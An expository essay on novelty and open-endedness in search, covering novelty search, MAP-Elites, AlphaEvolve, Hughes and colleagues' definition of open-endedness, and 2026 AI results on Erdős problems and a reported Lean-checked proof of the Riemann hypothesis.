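Suppose the goal is 10 metres east of the start, behind a wall. One corridor runs east to a dead end at the wall, a metre from the goal. The only open route first leads west, to a point 15 metres away. If the search keeps the robots that finish nearest the goal, it fills up with robots in the dead end and discards any that start along the open route.

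Novelty search ignores the goal and keeps robots that end up somewhere new. A robot's score is its average distance from the $k$ nearest end points among current and archived robots:

$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(x,\mu_i)$$

Once dozens of robots have stopped in the dead end, another that stops there scores close to zero. A robot that stops far to the west scores well, so the search makes altered copies of it, and some of the copies go farther along the open route. In the harder of Lehman and Stanley's two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for selection by distance.

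Novelty search needs a limited range of possible behaviors. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could count as novel by wandering off in any direction, and novelty search nearly always failed, as did search guided by the objective.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, also keeps track of quality. In the maze, it could work like this:

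1. The designer divides the floor into 400 squares and chooses a measure of quality, such as the length of the route.
2. The search picks a stored robot at random, alters its controller slightly and runs it.
3. If the new robot stops in an empty square, the search stores it there. If the square is occupied, the search keeps whichever robot took the shorter route.

A robot in the far west competes only with others that stopped in the same square, so robots near the goal can't displace it. Go-Explore keeps a similar archive of cells. MAP-Elites also depends on how the designer describes behaviour. If the maze had a locked door, a robot carrying the key would share a square with one that had no key, and the search might discard the robot with the key for taking a longer route. Adding more measurements soon becomes impractical, since ten with 20 intervals each would give about $10^{13}$ cells.

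### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies this kind of search to programs, using language models instead of random alterations. A person describes the problem and provides a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, the system then samples stored programs and prompts, has a language model propose changes, scores the results with the evaluator, and stores the highest-ranked correct programs. It preserves variety by using "islands" (populations that evolve mostly apart) or a grid like that of MAP-Elites.

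AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices that works for complex numbers and takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve also raised the known lower bound on how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists practical uses in scheduling data centres, designing circuits and improving compiler-generated code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports tests on 67 mathematical problems, in which AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most and improved on it in several.

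People still define much of the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The general method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

### Novelty that an observer can learn from

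AlphaEvolve stops being useful once it has found the best program for its evaluator. Researchers on open-endedness want systems that keep producing new things indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define such a system by its effect on an observer who tries to predict what it will produce. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting the $T$-th product after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are:

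- novel, meaning that for any $t$ and any later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with $\ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T)$
- learnable, meaning that $\ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T)$ whenever $t<t'<T$.

Given what the observer knows today, its predictions must therefore get worse the further ahead they reach, but observing more must always improve them. The noisy television meets neither condition, because static is as hard to predict in the next frame as in the millionth, and watching longer doesn't make it easier.

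A system that lists every possible program is a harder test. It could print all strings of 0s and 1s in order of length, since some of them encode programs. An observer who spots the rule predicts every string perfectly, so nothing is novel. An observer who never spots it and guesses each digit at random needs 10 bits of correction for a 10-digit string and 20 for a 20-digit one, so the strings are novel to that observer but not learnable.

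A third observer might learn the rule one digit at a time, starting from the right. After learning five digits, it needs 15 bits of correction for a 20-digit string, and after eight it needs 12. It would judge this mechanical counter to be open-ended for as long as it kept learning.

Hughes and colleagues accept that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and how much that observer can learn. They argue that open-endedness can be measured once the observer is fixed, for example by having people or language models judge what the system produces. They also warn that novelty and learnability don't guarantee that an open-ended system will ever produce a particular thing. The counter does eventually print every program, but it doesn't help anyone find a good one.

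### Whether anything new is ever represented

The counter suggests an argument that no agent ever builds a new representation:

1. Whatever an agent builds is a string in some language, such as a Python program or a list of network weights.
2. The language determines in advance which strings are possible.
3. The agent therefore only selects from what it could already represent.

The argument depends on equating "has a string in the language" with "is available to the agent". Before the driver had heard of the new railway station, she had no belief about it and could not plan to go there. Yet the argument implies that she could already represent it, because "take the train from the new station" is an English sentence.

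Many agents also have languages that cannot express every possibility. The learner with only two hypotheses about a coin, 0.2 and 0.6, could not state that the coin was fair. A richer language lets such an agent express possibilities that it could not express before, even in principle.

When the language can express every program, as it can under a universal prior, the amount of search needed to reach a given program is what matters. Testing every program of 100 bits, at a billion per second, would take 40 trillion years. In the example of the 12-operation program, uniform guessing has a one in ten million chance of finding the program in 100,000 tries. Adding the two new units to the library raises that chance to 99 per cent without changing the set of expressible programs.

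In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden drew a related distinction between exploring a conceptual space and transforming it. A conceptual space is a set of rules for generating ideas, such as the rules of a style of music or a branch of geometry. Exploring the space means finding ideas that its rules already allow. Transforming it means changing a rule to allow ideas that were impossible before, as when mathematicians dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

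Transforming one space is also exploring a larger space of possible rules, as Geraint Wiggins argued formally in 2006. Whether a change counts as exploration or transformation therefore depends on which rules one takes as fixed. An agent that gains a file-editing tool has transformed its own space of actions, while the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced it was exploring the space of Python programs. An agent that can only explore within a geometry can't drop one of its axioms, however long it works.

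### Open mathematical problems in 2026

AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator that can score candidates, but most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement. These problems can be tested too if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, because a computer can then check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used Lean to build a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. They built it for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

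Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with $300, 72 hours and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra raised its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Argument |
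|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can a set's largest number be if all its subsets have different sums? | disproved | 2 of 4 | matrices with special properties |
| 74 | Can a network that is almost two-colourable need infinitely many colours, however strict "almost" is? | disproved | 6 of 6 | elementary, in three versions |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set? | proved | 4 of 4 | elementary, in three versions |
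| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | proved | 1 of 3 | short counting argument |
| 571 | Which growth rates are possible for networks that avoid a given pattern? | proved | 1 of 3 | the most difficult of the five |

The proof of problem 548, open since 1962, is short enough to show what kind of novelty it contains. The claim is that a network of $n$ points and $m$ links must contain any given tree (a connected network without loops) of $k\le n$ points if $m>\frac{k-2}{2}n$. For $n=4$ and $k=3$, the tree is a pair of links that share a point, and any three links among four points must include such a pair, although two links need not.

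The proof counts the links from the first point to later points in every possible ordering of the points. The total is $2m(n-1)!$. By induction, this total is at most $(k-2)\,n!$ if the network does not contain the tree. Dividing both by $(n-1)!$ gives $2m\le(k-2)n$, so a network with more than $(k-2)n/2$ links must contain the tree.

Orderings, links and induction are standard, so this looks like a new combination of old concepts. For problem 1, Astra used matrices, and Bloom redescribed them in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. The proof of problem 571 is too poorly understood to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even famous problems can be solved by slightly adjusting known methods, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

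The scores probably understate what the models can work out, because they must also write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI result whose 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines to formalise. The count has also risen since, to 17 of the 68 problems solved by anyone as of October 29, according to Epoch AI's running record of the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs.

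On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement from two Lean organisations that certified it a day later. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked the proof and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

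In March, Terence Tao said that such a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The account in Alpöge (2026) fits the second description better. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler counterpart of the problem. That method relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times an expression vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work toward a setting where two quite different ideas could be combined. Those ideas led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts, an existing technique, with each lift imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain length of about $\sqrt X$ lifts for primes up to $X$.

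This is a participant's account, and Alpöge says he hasn't mastered parts of the mathematics. He also guided the search, so the account is weaker evidence of what a model can find alone than the Erdős benchmark is.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, and that this one has not. The Lean checks are strong evidence that the theorem is true, whether or not the argument counts as a proof. But mathematicians can't use a concept in the argument that they haven't yet found. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported Fields medallist James Maynard's view that nobody fully understood the proof.

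That may change. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth the length of the original. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, though it still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them. Human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a related result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

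A practical test for a new concept is whether it helps with problems other than the one it came from. DreamCoder applies a similar test when it keeps a fragment that shortens several programs. One AI solution has passed a version of this test. Quanta Magazine reports that it used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. The solution was novel because it connected an existing branch of mathematics to the problem.

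People had also stated the question in the Erdős benchmark and the Riemann proof. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. A model that proves a long-open conjecture has to formulate such lemmas itself, but someone else has already stated the conjecture.
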